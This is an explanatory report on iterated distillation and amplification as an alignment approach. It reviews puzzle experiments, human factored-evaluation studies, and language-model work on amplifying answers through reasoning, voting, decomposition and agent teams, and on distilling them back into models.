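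*A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI* also includes debate, in which two models argue before a human judge and train to win. Christiano and colleagues had treated it as a separate approach. In their scheme, an independent copy of X answers each subquestion, whereas in a debate the answer comes from a debater defending a position.

Defined most broadly, iterated amplification is any method that alternates between making a model stronger and training a fast model on the result. This definition includes AlphaGo Zero, and it is difficult to say which methods it excludes. It is useful for comparing methods, but we may learn little about one method from evidence that another works. For example, AlphaGo Zero's success at Go is weak evidence that people can split up questions about transit policy.

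### Conditions for success

For IDA to produce a model that is both aligned and far more capable than people, at least three things have to be true:

1. Distillation preserves alignment. If the overseer is aligned, the fast model must act as the overseer would, without losing anything the overseer values or acquiring aims of its own.
2. Amplification preserves alignment. When H combines many aligned copies, the resulting system must be aligned too.
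3. Some people can keep amplifying without limit. There must be a level of general ability above which a person could eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could solve, given unlimited time and memory and assistants as able as themselves. Some real people must be above that level.

The first two conditions allow an argument by induction. If the loop starts with an aligned person and both steps always preserve alignment, every later model is also aligned. Whether either step is that reliable is a separate and much harder question.

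The third condition is about ability. To support it, Christiano and colleagues point out that organizations often do far better than individuals, and that copies of X should be easier to manage than employees. The copies have no office politics or conflicting interests, because each is trained only to answer the question it gets. They can also work one after another when a task can't be split into parallel parts.

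But some problems may need a flash of insight that comes only when one mind holds the whole problem. Hubinger gives this as a reason a tree of people could fall short, however large it is. The condition requires only that the people whose work the model learns from can break such problems down, and they could be specially trained to do so.

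## Has the full scheme been shown to work?

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues got the whole loop to work on small puzzles with exact answers, using a short program to do the overseer's job. Their experiments are still the clearest test of IDA, but they don't show whether people can do the overseer's job or what happens when a question has no exact answer.

### Five puzzles

In each puzzle, X receives a set of facts, such as the links in a network, and answers questions about them. H can look up single facts but never sees the whole set. The last column gives the number of calls to H during training.

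| Puzzle | Facts | Typical question | What H can look up | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation of 64 numbers | Where does 5 end up after 37 steps? | Where one step leads | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | A table for a function f, and 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | One definition, or one entry in the table | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six binary digits | What is the total for all strings with 0 in first place and 1 in fourth? | The value of one string | 10,000 |
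| Shortest path | A network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | A random neighbour of x, or whether a link exists | 24,000 |
| Union find | 64 points in several separate trees, with one labelled point in each | Which label belongs to x's tree? | A random neighbour, whether two points are connected, or a point's label | 20,000 |

H was a hand-coded algorithm that split every question by a fixed rule. For the wildcard question in the table, it asks X for the total with the second digit set to 0 and the total with it set to 1, then adds the two. Splitting until every digit is fixed would take 16 lookups, one for each way of filling the four free digits. Following the rule like this is inefficient on all five puzzles, so X has to learn a faster method.

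Efficient methods for all five puzzles already exist, and OpenAI described them as solutions "which we pretend we don't know". The company postponed using a real person as H because of the complications. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. They wanted IDA to match that model with less information, and did not expect it to do better.

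### Raising the difficulty

Training began with puzzles of size 8, such as a permutation of eight numbers, and worked up to size 64. The size increased whenever X's predictions matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from the amplified system, and the rule didn't test whether they were correct, so the puzzles would also have grown if X and the amplified system had agreed on wrong answers.

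H returned a question mark when the subanswers it received were inconsistent or were not enough to determine an answer. The 85% rule ignored these cases, because a model can easily learn to predict question marks without learning to solve the puzzle. The supervised model also needed the gradual increase in puzzle size to learn in a reasonable time, so that requirement is not specific to IDA.

To keep training stable, the amplified system used an average of X's versions over about 1,000 batches. A full run took 100,000 to 200,000 batches. Early trials suggested that averaging helped without slowing training much.

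### What the experiments found

IDA solved all five puzzles about as well as supervised learning did, and was at worst modestly slower to learn. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert, H, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. At a minute each and 40 hours a week, a person would take ten weeks to handle 24,000 calls and about 80 years to give ten million answers. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, because imitating how a person splits questions might require a good language model.

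X still trained on millions of examples, but H′ and earlier versions of X produced them. The amplified system called X and H′ between 3 and 10 times to answer one question, and X then trained on that answer about ten times. Producing an answer therefore took about as much computation as learning from it, which roughly doubled the total computation per question. X also processed each set of facts once and then answered many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

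For permutations, the researchers plotted the accuracy of X and of the amplified system for each range of powers. The amplified system improves first on squares and cubes, quickly approaching 100%, because H needs only lookups for those. X then improves on them too. The amplified system next improves on powers 4 to 7, X follows, and so on up to powers 32 to 63. The curves show the rounds of IDA even though the researchers ran all the processes at once rather than in scheduled rounds.

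X is less accurate than the amplified system in every range, and the gap shows how much X still has to learn from it at that level. It would be more worrying if the gap closed while both were still often wrong. The curves have a sawtooth shape because accuracy drops each time the puzzles get larger.

### Where the truth comes from

IDA has no equivalent of the winner of a Go game to keep X's answers correct. In these experiments, X's answers stayed correct because the answers to the primitive questions (the lookups in the table above) came from the puzzle instead of from X, so every complete chain of reasoning ended in a true fact. H's rules were also correct, so only one answer to each question was consistent with the rules and the facts, and training could settle on that answer without anyone giving it to X.

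The result of a Go game provides stronger grounding than lookups do, because a loss counts against the network's judgement whatever reasoning led to it. Lookups supply true facts at the start of the reasoning, but they can't expose a bad rule for combining them. If the programmer had forgotten the final single step in the rule for odd powers, the error would have grown from level to level, with H giving the 2nd power for the 3rd, the 4th for the 6th and the 8th for the 13th. X would have learned these answers, and the 85% rule would have let it move on to larger puzzles. Only a comparison with the answer key would have revealed the mistake.

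For a transit plan, some chains end in facts, such as what a similar line cost to build, and others end in a judgement by H, such as how much disruption a shorter journey is worth. Even the facts may be wrong. If 1% of lookups had given a wrong answer, and any error spoiled the result, a chain of 63 steps would have been right only about 53% of the time.

The shortest-path puzzle is the most encouraging of the five in this respect, because the loop worked even though H relied on X's own estimates of distance. It needed more calls to H than any other puzzle. But H could recognize a distance of 1 without help from X, and correct estimates could spread from there.

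Christiano and colleagues stated that their results do not show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. The puzzles also involve no value judgements, so the experiments tested whether X's answers were accurate, not whether X was aligned.

### An overseer that makes mistakes

The overseer, H, never broke its own rules in the 2018 experiments, but a human overseer would. Richard Möhn, with funding from Christiano, set out to study what happens when the overseer sometimes fails. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to investigate when amplification makes failures more common and when it makes them rarer, both in the original system and in a version that used reinforcement learning. If failures build up, IDA may need a separate procedure to make the model more reliable, such as putting each question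 to several copies and taking a vote.

The code for the 2018 paper came with a warning not to expect it to run. Möhn and William Saunders got it working, and a very small model could reach nearly 100% accuracy on easy permutation puzzles in about 4,000 training steps. Their work is a useful check on the original result, though it used the same code.

Möhn then introduced failures by the overseer. The averaged version of X became more reliable than the amplified system it was copying, whereas in the 2018 curves the amplified system was ahead. X probably did better because the failures were scattered. If H gives the right answer 90% of the time and various wrong ones otherwise, the right answer is still the best prediction of what H will say, and X can learn it. In 2018 H made no random errors for X to smooth out. X couldn't smooth out a consistent error like the forgotten step, because it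 would see the same wrong answer every time.

That was the one encouraging result from a small first round of experiments. Möhn reported that the other experiments either confirmed what was already clear from the code or were useless because of mistakes in running them. Möhn left alignment research in 2020, and no results from the reinforcement-learning version seem to have appeared.

### Ought's projects

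As of July 2019, the 2018 paper was the only one that had implemented IDA, according to Evans and colleagues. They proposed three follow-up projects in a document for Ought, a non-profit that studied how to delegate open-ended thinking to people and machines. They weren't working on the projects themselves and hoped others would take them up.

The first project was to apply IDA to school mathematics. In one example from Evans and colleagues, g(y) = y − 2 and f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³, and the task is to find the derivative of f at x = 1. A model could first rewrite f as 3x³ + x² − 2x, then differentiate it to get 9x² + 2x − 2, and then substitute 1 to get 9. On a large set of school problems, a model trained by supervised learning had answered 76% correctly when the test questions resembled the training questions, but only 50% when they went beyond the training range, for example by using larger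 numbers. Evans and colleagues hoped that splitting the harder questions into steps would narrow this gap. They also wanted to know how well the loop worked when there was noise, and whether it could learn from examples of people splitting questions.

The second project would have trained a model on the steps that computer programs take as they run, which already break large tasks into smaller ones. The third would have taught a model to choose between answering quickly on its own and using the slower amplified system.

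None of the three seems to have led to published results. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) does describe some related machine learning work, led by Saunders. One system used GPT-2, an early language model, to split up questions such as "Which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last?" It looked up the parts on Google, combined the results and got about 30% of the questions right. In another test, a model learned to split up estimation problems. For example, to find the number of cells in a tiny frog, it should divide the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. Its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time, which may understate its ability because a different split can be just as good. Ought called these results weak initial evidence. Neither project involved training a model to give the combined answer in one call, so neither tested the loop.

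Most of Ought's experiments used only people. In March 2019 it switched from having participants split up a task to having them split up the job of judging an answer, because interesting tasks had needed enormous trees of subquestions. Ought also argued that demonstrations alone are not enough to train a model that can't copy them exactly, because they don't show which departures from the demonstration are worse than others. Judging which of two answers is better gives the model a reward to learn from.

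The trees for judging answers grew large too. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then tried short arguments about film reviews, with each participant seeing only one step. Participants who judged a claim without any supporting argument did no better than chance, and Ought (2020) found that adding one or two levels of argument improved the judgments. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) calls the method "brittle" even for arguments of one to five steps.

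These experiments put people in H's place, which the 2018 paper did not do. They suggest that a person's decisions would be much noisier than a program's. Wei Dai, commenting on Evans's summary, found the experiments inconclusive and could not find any later ones. Ought went on to work on forecasting and then on Elicit, an AI research assistant.

### Language models since 2024

No published test since 2024 appears to run the whole loop with a language model on questions without an answer key and report how the answers change from round to round. Some projects, including OpenAI's work on summarizing books, tested amplification without the rest of the loop.

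The closest thing to a demonstration is *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), which presents five language models that the company Deep Cogito says it trained with IDA. For amplification, a model spends more computation on a question, for example by reasoning step by step, checking its answers or producing several of them. The company then trains the model to reach the improved result more directly, and repeats the cycle. No human overseer splits the questions, so this is IDA only in the broad sense that also covers AlphaGo Zero.

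Deep Cogito says it uses IDA in all domains, including those where no program can check an answer. It does not explain how it decides which of two such answers is better, the part of IDA that most needs testing. It reports that its model with 70 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, outperformed Meta's Llama 3.3 model of the same size on standard benchmarks. This shows that the company's training as a whole worked well on those benchmarks, but not how much each round of IDA added or whether the model improved on open-ended questions.

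Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extends the method to a model with 671 billion parameters. The company says this model matched a recent version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, while using 60% less text to reason. Successful distillation could explain this, since a model that has learned the results of long reasoning should need less of it. But Deep Cogito also trained the model to avoid digressions, which alone could have shortened its reasoning. All eight Cogito models together cost less than $3.5 million, including data and more than a thousand training experiments, so a public test of the loop need not be very expensive.

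Other researchers have trained language models without correct answers but do not present their methods as IDA. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, reward a model according to how likely an evaluator is to say yes to questions such as "Is the answer correct?" They report accuracy comparable to training with labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes training Llama models on labels that Llama models had produced. On school mathematics problems, this gave 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for training on the correct labels. On a test of truthfulness, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. As in 2018, the researchers could measure how well the method worked because both tests had an answer key.

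## How can many calls to a language model beat one?

In IDA, amplification has to produce a better answer than a single call would. The four main ways to do this with a language model are to let it reason for longer, draw many answers and pick one, split the task among copies of the model, and give it information it didn't have. More calls help only if something in the process favours better answers over worse ones, and each method does this differently.

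### Longer reasoning

A language model runs its network once for every token it writes. If it writes out its reasoning before answering, the network runs many more times, and each run can build on the text so far. Typically the model breaks the question into steps, works through them, rechecks anything doubtful and then answers.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested four models on questions that take several linked facts to answer. Average accuracy rose from 29.0% when the models could use up to 100 tokens for reasoning to 39.0% when they could use up to 500. Part of this gain came from letting the models reason at all, since 100 tokens is too few for a useful train of thought. Telling the models to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering didn't reliably improve accuracy further. It helped some Gemini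 models, but the average at the 500-token limit was 36.6% with this instruction.

The model has to detect errors in its own reasoning here, because nothing outside it picks the better answer. If it misses an error, the extra steps build on that error.

### Many samples

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. A developer can run the model several times and take the most common answer. In *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a single run averaged 67.0% across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and a majority vote of five runs averaged 74.7%. Voting works when the right answer comes up more often than any one wrong answer. It also needs answers that can match, so it can't choose among five transit plans, which will all be different.

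The alternative is to have a model judge the candidates. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, did this with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 500 software repair tasks:

1. The model makes eight independent attempts at a repair.
2. Critics, which are further calls to a model, look at each attempt and reject the ones that seem wrong.
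3. Comparators, also model calls, judge the surviving attempts in pairs, and the attempt that wins the most pairings becomes the answer.

A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. At least one of the eight attempts was correct on 79.0%, and the selection procedure reached 76.4% without using the hidden tests that determined the score. It gained 9.4 percentage points over a single attempt, out of the 12 that a perfect judge would have gained.

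The comparator doesn't have to be good, only better than chance. Suppose it prefers the correct attempt with probability ½ + σ. If it compares the same pair r times and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

e^(−2rσ²)

If a comparator is right 60% of the time and its votes are independent, the majority of 101 votes would be right about 98% of the time. But the votes may not be independent, because a comparator that misjudges a particular repair may make the same mistake in every vote.

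Making more attempts doesn't help if the judge has no information about their quality. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a task where almost every attempt is good but the judge has no way to tell which ones are bad. Even a good judge also needs at least one correct attempt to choose from. In 89% of the tasks that their system failed, none of the eight attempts was correct, and doubling the number of attempts raised the best score a perfect judge could reach only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

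### More information

A model can also do better on a second attempt if it learns something from the first. For example, it can write a program, run it, and use any error message to revise it. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) trained models to make such revisions one at a time, starting from their own earlier attempts. The models could then keep improving a solution for more steps than they typically took in training.

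Information can help the judge as well as the writer. Sunkaraneni and colleagues took a fixed set of repairs by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and gave the comparator access to the rest of the code. This raised the comparator's edge, σ, from 0.04 to 0.09, the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%, and the share of the available gain that the system recovered from 24% to 40%. The repairs were the same in both cases, so better judging accounts for the whole improvement.

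The information has to help show whether the answer is good. An error message does, because it comes from running the program. A transit planner can look up ridership on similar lines, which is useful evidence, but gets no error message when the plan is bad.

### Dividing a book

Splitting a task among copies of a model is the method closest to IDA as Christiano described it. There is some reason to think models need this help. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier tests in which a model could answer every subquestion but still got about 40% of the full questions wrong. Prompting it to ask and answer the subquestions along the way narrowed the gap.

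The first large test of decomposition with a language model was on books. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used versions of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the books in their training set averaged more than 100,000 words. Their system worked like this:

1. A program cuts the book into short passages.
2. The model summarizes each passage, with summaries of earlier passages as context.
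3. The program joins a group of summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarizes the result.
4. Step 3 repeats at higher levels until there is one summary of the whole book.

To train the model, people wrote summaries of individual pieces and picked the better summary from pairs the model had written. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which might itself be a set of summaries, so nobody had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that whole-book training data would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

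The final test used 40 popular books from 2020, which were too new to be in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

Whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries of single pieces, because errors from every level ended up in the final text. Some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine to dance by asking for her hand. The model reported a marriage proposal, because his meaning is clear from the rest of the chapter but not from the passage.

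A model that could read more at once would probably avoid that mistake. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which resentment between two characters builds through small details across a whole book. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme is lost before the final summary, even if every chapter summary is good.

In this project, a program did all the splitting, based on length. The results show that people can supervise a long task in pieces, but not whether a model can work out how to divide one.

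### Dividing questions by hand

Ought, the non-profit whose experiments with people came up in the previous section, later had its developers design the splits themselves. Reppert and colleagues describe this procedure, which they used to improve Elicit, Ought's research assistant. A developer starts with a simple split, runs it on questions with known answers, and checks the intermediate steps to find where the failures began. The developer then improves that step or divides it further, and runs the new version.

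The starting point was Elicit's existing method, which picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and answered from that.

| Task | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Say how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The placebo result rests on only 20 items, so 25% and 65% correspond to 5 and 13 items. The developers had also built a more elaborate way to split up the task of deciding whether a trial used a placebo at all, which raised accuracy from 71% to 98%. A simple rule that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94% on that task, but only 10% on describing the placebo.

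Decomposition also accounts for only part of the other two gains. Better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61% on the treatment question and from 38% to 55% on the language-processing papers. The rest of each gain came from showing the model experts' worked examples, which gives it more information but doesn't divide the task any further.

The developers relied on known answers throughout. Without them, a developer could still catch some mistakes by reading the intermediate steps, but would have no overall score for judging whether a new way of splitting the task was an improvement.

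### Letting the model divide the task

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split its input. Their system stores the user's whole input as a variable in a programming environment, and the top-level model receives only a few facts about it, such as its length and opening words. That model then writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other model calls, often hundreds in one loop. The code stores the results in more variables. The top-level model receives short extracts of what its code prints, writes more code, and eventually marks one variable as the final answer.

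They tested this with GPT-5 as the top model and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls. "Levels" in the table means how deep the calls could go. With more than one level, a sub-call can make sub-calls of its own.

| System | Research across 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting entries | Finding matching pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code but no sub-calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
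| One level of sub-calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the document task because the input was too long for the model, and nearly all of the improvement there came from searching the input with code. Sub-calls mattered more on the other two tasks, where almost every entry affects the answer. The pairs result is the most striking, because the input was short enough for GPT-5 to read in full. On that task, a run with up to three levels cost about 39 cents on average, compared with 16 cents for GPT-5 alone.

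The same system did worse with deeper calls when it used Qwen3-Coder. Its score on the counting task fell from 48.0 with one level of calls to 26.0 with two. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors in its code, and deeper levels gave it more chances to make them.

How the model splits the task also matters. Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made of parts that depend on each other. It solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive model. But its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%, and on computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems, its scores rose to 32.0% in mathematics, 46.0% in computer science and 65.6% overall. In IDA, dividing problems well is up to H, or to H′ after it has learned from H.

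### One agent or a team

Many developers now build teams of agents, which are models that act in steps and use tools. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and design, with the same limit on total steps. On financial analysis, the average score was 34.9% for a single agent and 63.1% for a team with a coordinator. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, the single agent scored 56.8% and every kind of team scored lower, with the worst at 17.0%.

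The reasons for much of the difference appear in the records of the runs. Financial research has lines of inquiry that agents can follow in parallel. To build a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, even though all three could already see the inventory.

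Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. A simple model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests why there might be such a point. Suppose that each round of discussion corrects a wrong agent with probability a and misleads a right one with probability b. If a fraction p of agents are right beforehand, the change after one round is

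(1 − p)a − pb

which is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, discussion helps a team that starts out 50% right and hurts one that starts out 90% right. The threshold depends on a and b, so there is no reason to expect 45% everywhere.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service. In their main comparison, teams did 28 points worse than single agents on average, and did worse even in the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit. However, the agent that planned the work had never seen descriptions of the tools, which only a second agent could use. About three quarters of the planner's orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. The study is therefore better evidence against having an agent plan without knowing the tools than against teams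 in general.

Teams also use more computation, which makes many comparisons unfair. If five agents answer, read one another's answers and then answer again, and a prompt is as long as an answer, the discussion uses as much computation as 20 independent samples. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single run. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with several samples instead of one. In the study where a single run scored 67.0% and a vote of five scored 74.7%, debate among five agents scored 71.5%. The vote counted the answers the agents gave before debating, so on average the debate made the result worse.

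Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest. They offer a theoretical reason. If Y is the right answer, C is everything the single agent can read and M is a message written from C, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one thing tells us about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the text it came from, so an ideal reader would always do at least as well with the full text. Real models are not ideal readers and often miss things in long inputs. In that case a team that divides and filters the material may do better, which would fit GPT-5's failure on the pairs task.

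The argument also assumes that one agent could have read everything. Sometimes each agent holds different information, and they can combine it only by sending messages. *TeamGym* (2026) reports such a test, in which success rose from 55.3% to 78.6% when the limit on each message was raised from 32 tokens to 128. Raising it to 256 brought no further gain.

### Which tasks can be divided?

Christiano's standard for a useful split is much lower than the one in these equal-budget comparisons. The combined answer only has to beat the answer from one call, even if the split is inefficient. The debate met this standard, scoring 71.5% against the single run's 67.0%.

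But a developer who can get 74.7% from the same agents by counting votes has no reason to train on the debate. Decomposition is most useful when other methods don't work, for example when the material is too long to read at once, when answers can't be put to a vote, or when people want to check the work in parts. It also has to keep helping, because one improvement is enough for only one round of IDA, and H has to find ways to improve on each new model.

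Ought's experiments with film reviews suggest that this might be hard. Participants caught some false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was plausible, which was a serious weakness. If each person wrongly rejects a sound step 10% of the time, a sound five-step argument passes only 59% of the time. Asking several people about each step would reduce random errors, but not errors caused by everyone lacking the same context.

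The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a broader objection in 2022. He thought people's long experience of working in groups showed that they are bad at dividing up hard, unfamiliar problems. He accepted that some problems divide well, and gave assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. He also accepted that a group of 100 can always match one person, since one member can do the whole job alone, but he doubted whether the group could do as well when each member does only a small piece. A scheme that relies on division for everything has to divide every subproblem too, and a single subproblem that can't be divided could block the whole effort. He was more hopeful about mathematics than about problems that involve the real world.

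One reply is that groups of people fail for reasons, such as office politics, that wouldn't apply to copies of a model. Wentworth answered that the copies imitate people in most of these schemes, so they would probably have human failings too. The reply also doesn't address the worst of the difficulty, since the book summarizer lost the slow build-up of resentment without any office politics.

Another reply is that a single person also thinks in pieces. Someone who works on a problem for years has one thought at a time, and each depends on what they remember or have written down. If a tree of people could pass on equally good notes, it might do anything the one person could. This is fair in principle, but it depends heavily on the notes. A person who has spent a year on a problem knows many things they have never put into words, including which details are likely to matter later.

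The piece of a task that one call can handle is also getting larger. GPT-3 could read about three pages at a time when it summarized books, while GPT-5 could take in 272,000 tokens, enough for most novels. In IDA the pieces should also grow because each new model learns to do in one call what took many calls to the previous model. Larger pieces don't guarantee that every problem can be divided, but they make each call less like a person who sees only a fragment of the problem for a few minutes.

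Historical examples probably can't settle the matter, because each side can keep finding cases that suit it. A better test would measure whether copies of a model, each seeing only part of a problem, can solve problems that the model can't solve in one call, however long it reasons. The recursive model's results on pairs of entries come fairly close to this test, but those questions have exact answers and an obvious way to divide them, and a transit plan has neither.

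## How are the better answers trained back into the model?

Without distillation, amplification soon takes too much compute. If one round uses 20 model calls to improve on a single call, a second round uses 400 and a third uses 8,000. After each round, distillation trains the model to produce the improved answers in a single call, so the next round again takes only 20. Developers of language models do this in several ways, which differ mainly in who writes the text the model trains on and how much information the training signal gives about each word.

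### Copying good answers

The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on each question x and the amplified system's final answer y, much as Christiano and colleagues trained X. Training minimizes

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where π is the model's policy, yₜ is the t-th token of the answer and y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before it. This is the same cross-entropy loss that trains AlphaGo Zero's move probabilities, except that a written answer shows only the token the system chose and not how close the alternatives came.

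This kind of training teaches the model to continue text that someone else wrote, but in use the model has to continue its own, and after a mistake it may be in a situation that never came up in training. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, call this mismatch exposure bias. Fine-tuning also treats every token of the answer as correct. The researchers fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 4 E2B, on questions and answers it had generated itself. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 37.5% to 38.8%. When they replaced three quarters of the answers with wrong ones, it scored 33.1%.

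The obvious remedy is to check the answers before training on them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes *STaR*, a 2022 method that does this for problems with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning, the developer trains it on the attempts that reach the right answer, and the cycle repeats. This is a form of expert iteration in which the model and an answer key together serve as the expert.

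Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, show what the filter would do with unlimited data. Let α(q) be the share of the model's answers to question q that pass the check. After one round, the probability of each passing answer a would be

π_new(a | q) = π(a | q) / α(q)

and the probability of every other answer would be zero. A model that gets a question right 30% of the time would then get it right every time. No real model improves this much in one round, because it learns from a limited sample. The formula also shows what a filter can't do. It changes how often the model gives answers that it could already give, and a question that the model always gets wrong contributes nothing.

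A model can still learn from failed attempts if it trains on something other than the attempt. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, had a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, try to repair software, look at the record of the attempt and any test feedback, and write an explanation of what had gone right or wrong. The model then trained only on the explanation. On the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, the share of tasks it solved rose from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates, while reinforcement learning on test results reached 48.0% after 40. In two separate runs, each on a single task that the original model had failed all 64 times, the trained models eventually solved the task in 1.75% and 3.29% of attempts. Training progress levelled off at around 20 updates, and Light and colleagues suspect that the explanations had become repetitive.

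### Scoring the student's own words

On-policy distillation deals with exposure bias by having the student write the training text:

1. The student writes a response y to a question q.
2. At every token, a teacher model reads the question and the student's text so far, and gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Evolving Errors*, write the objective as

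L = (1/|y|) Σⱼ D( p_T(· | q, y₍<ⱼ₎) ‖ p_θ(· | q, y₍<ⱼ₎) )

where p_T is the teacher, p_θ is the student and |y| is the length of the response in tokens. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). Suppose the teacher gives 90% to "add" and 10% to "multiply", while the student is split evenly. The divergence is then 0.37, and it falls to zero if the student comes to agree.

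KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With the teacher first, as here, it penalizes the student most for ruling out something the teacher might write. Putting the student first gives the reverse KL, which is 0.51 in the example and penalizes the student most for writing something the teacher would not. The student can then settle on one good way of continuing instead of covering them all.

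On-policy distillation provides much more information than a reward. If a long solution has a wrong sign in its third line, a reward of zero doesn't show where the mistake is, but a good teacher's probabilities differ sharply from the student's at that line and less elsewhere.

This method is difficult to use for IDA because the teacher has to give probabilities for the next token at any point in the student's text. A single model computes these every time it runs, but H working with a hundred copies of X produces only a finished answer. On-policy distillation is therefore better suited to cases where the teacher is a stronger model than to cases where it is a slow system whose answers a faster model must learn to produce.

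### Giving the teacher extra information

Self-distillation offers a way around this. The teacher is the same model as the student, or an earlier copy, but its prompt also includes some information z that the student doesn't get. The objective is the same except for one extra term:

L = (1/|y|) Σⱼ D( p_T(· | q, z, y₍<ⱼ₎) ‖ p_θ(· | q, y₍<ⱼ₎) )

The information can come from a slow process. For example, a model might draft a comparison of two transit systems, and twenty more calls might produce a critique of the draft. With the critique in its prompt, the model can assign better probabilities to every word of the draft, and the student learns to write as if the critique were in its own prompt.

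Sick and colleagues found that Gemma's score on MMLU rose from 37.5% to 47.7% when the teacher was given a worked solution and answer that the model had generated for each question. With a solution to a different question on the same topic, the score was only 40.2%, so most of the gain came from matching the solution to the question. When three quarters of the answers were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, compared with 5.7 for fine-tuning. They attribute this to the teacher using the answer as a hint, which shifts its predictions only as far as the hint is plausible to the model.

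Feedback on the student's own attempt can be more useful to the teacher than a full solution. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared giving the teacher a full solution with giving it a critique of each step in the student's reasoning. The critique did better by 5.27 percentage points, and beat reinforcement learning from a right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 points. A reference solution usually takes a different route from the student's, so the teacher pushes the student to change even the steps it got right. Li and colleagues add that a student may learn to imitate such solutions without learning how to recover from an error. They gave the teacher a short hint about the first flawed step, let the student retry, and wrote a new hint if it failed again. This improved average accuracy in mathematics by up to 3.6 points over the best alternative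 they tried.

Their hints came from reference solutions that matched known answers, so the information had already passed an outside check. A critique of a transit plan has had no such check. If it contains a mistaken cost estimate that the model finds plausible, the student will learn the mistake.

### Why the gains level off

Repeating any of these methods should help, because a better model produces better training data. Liu and colleagues worked out how far this feedback goes when a model trains on its own correct answers. Each round uses n questions. If x is the model's current accuracy, then with high probability, and leaving out a small correction,

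next accuracy ≥ 1 − γ − k/√x

Here γ is the share of questions on which the model may do much worse than its average, and k shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The square root appears because a model with accuracy x produces about xn correct answers to learn from, and the error from learning on a sample shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A better model has more of its own answers accepted, which makes the next model even better.

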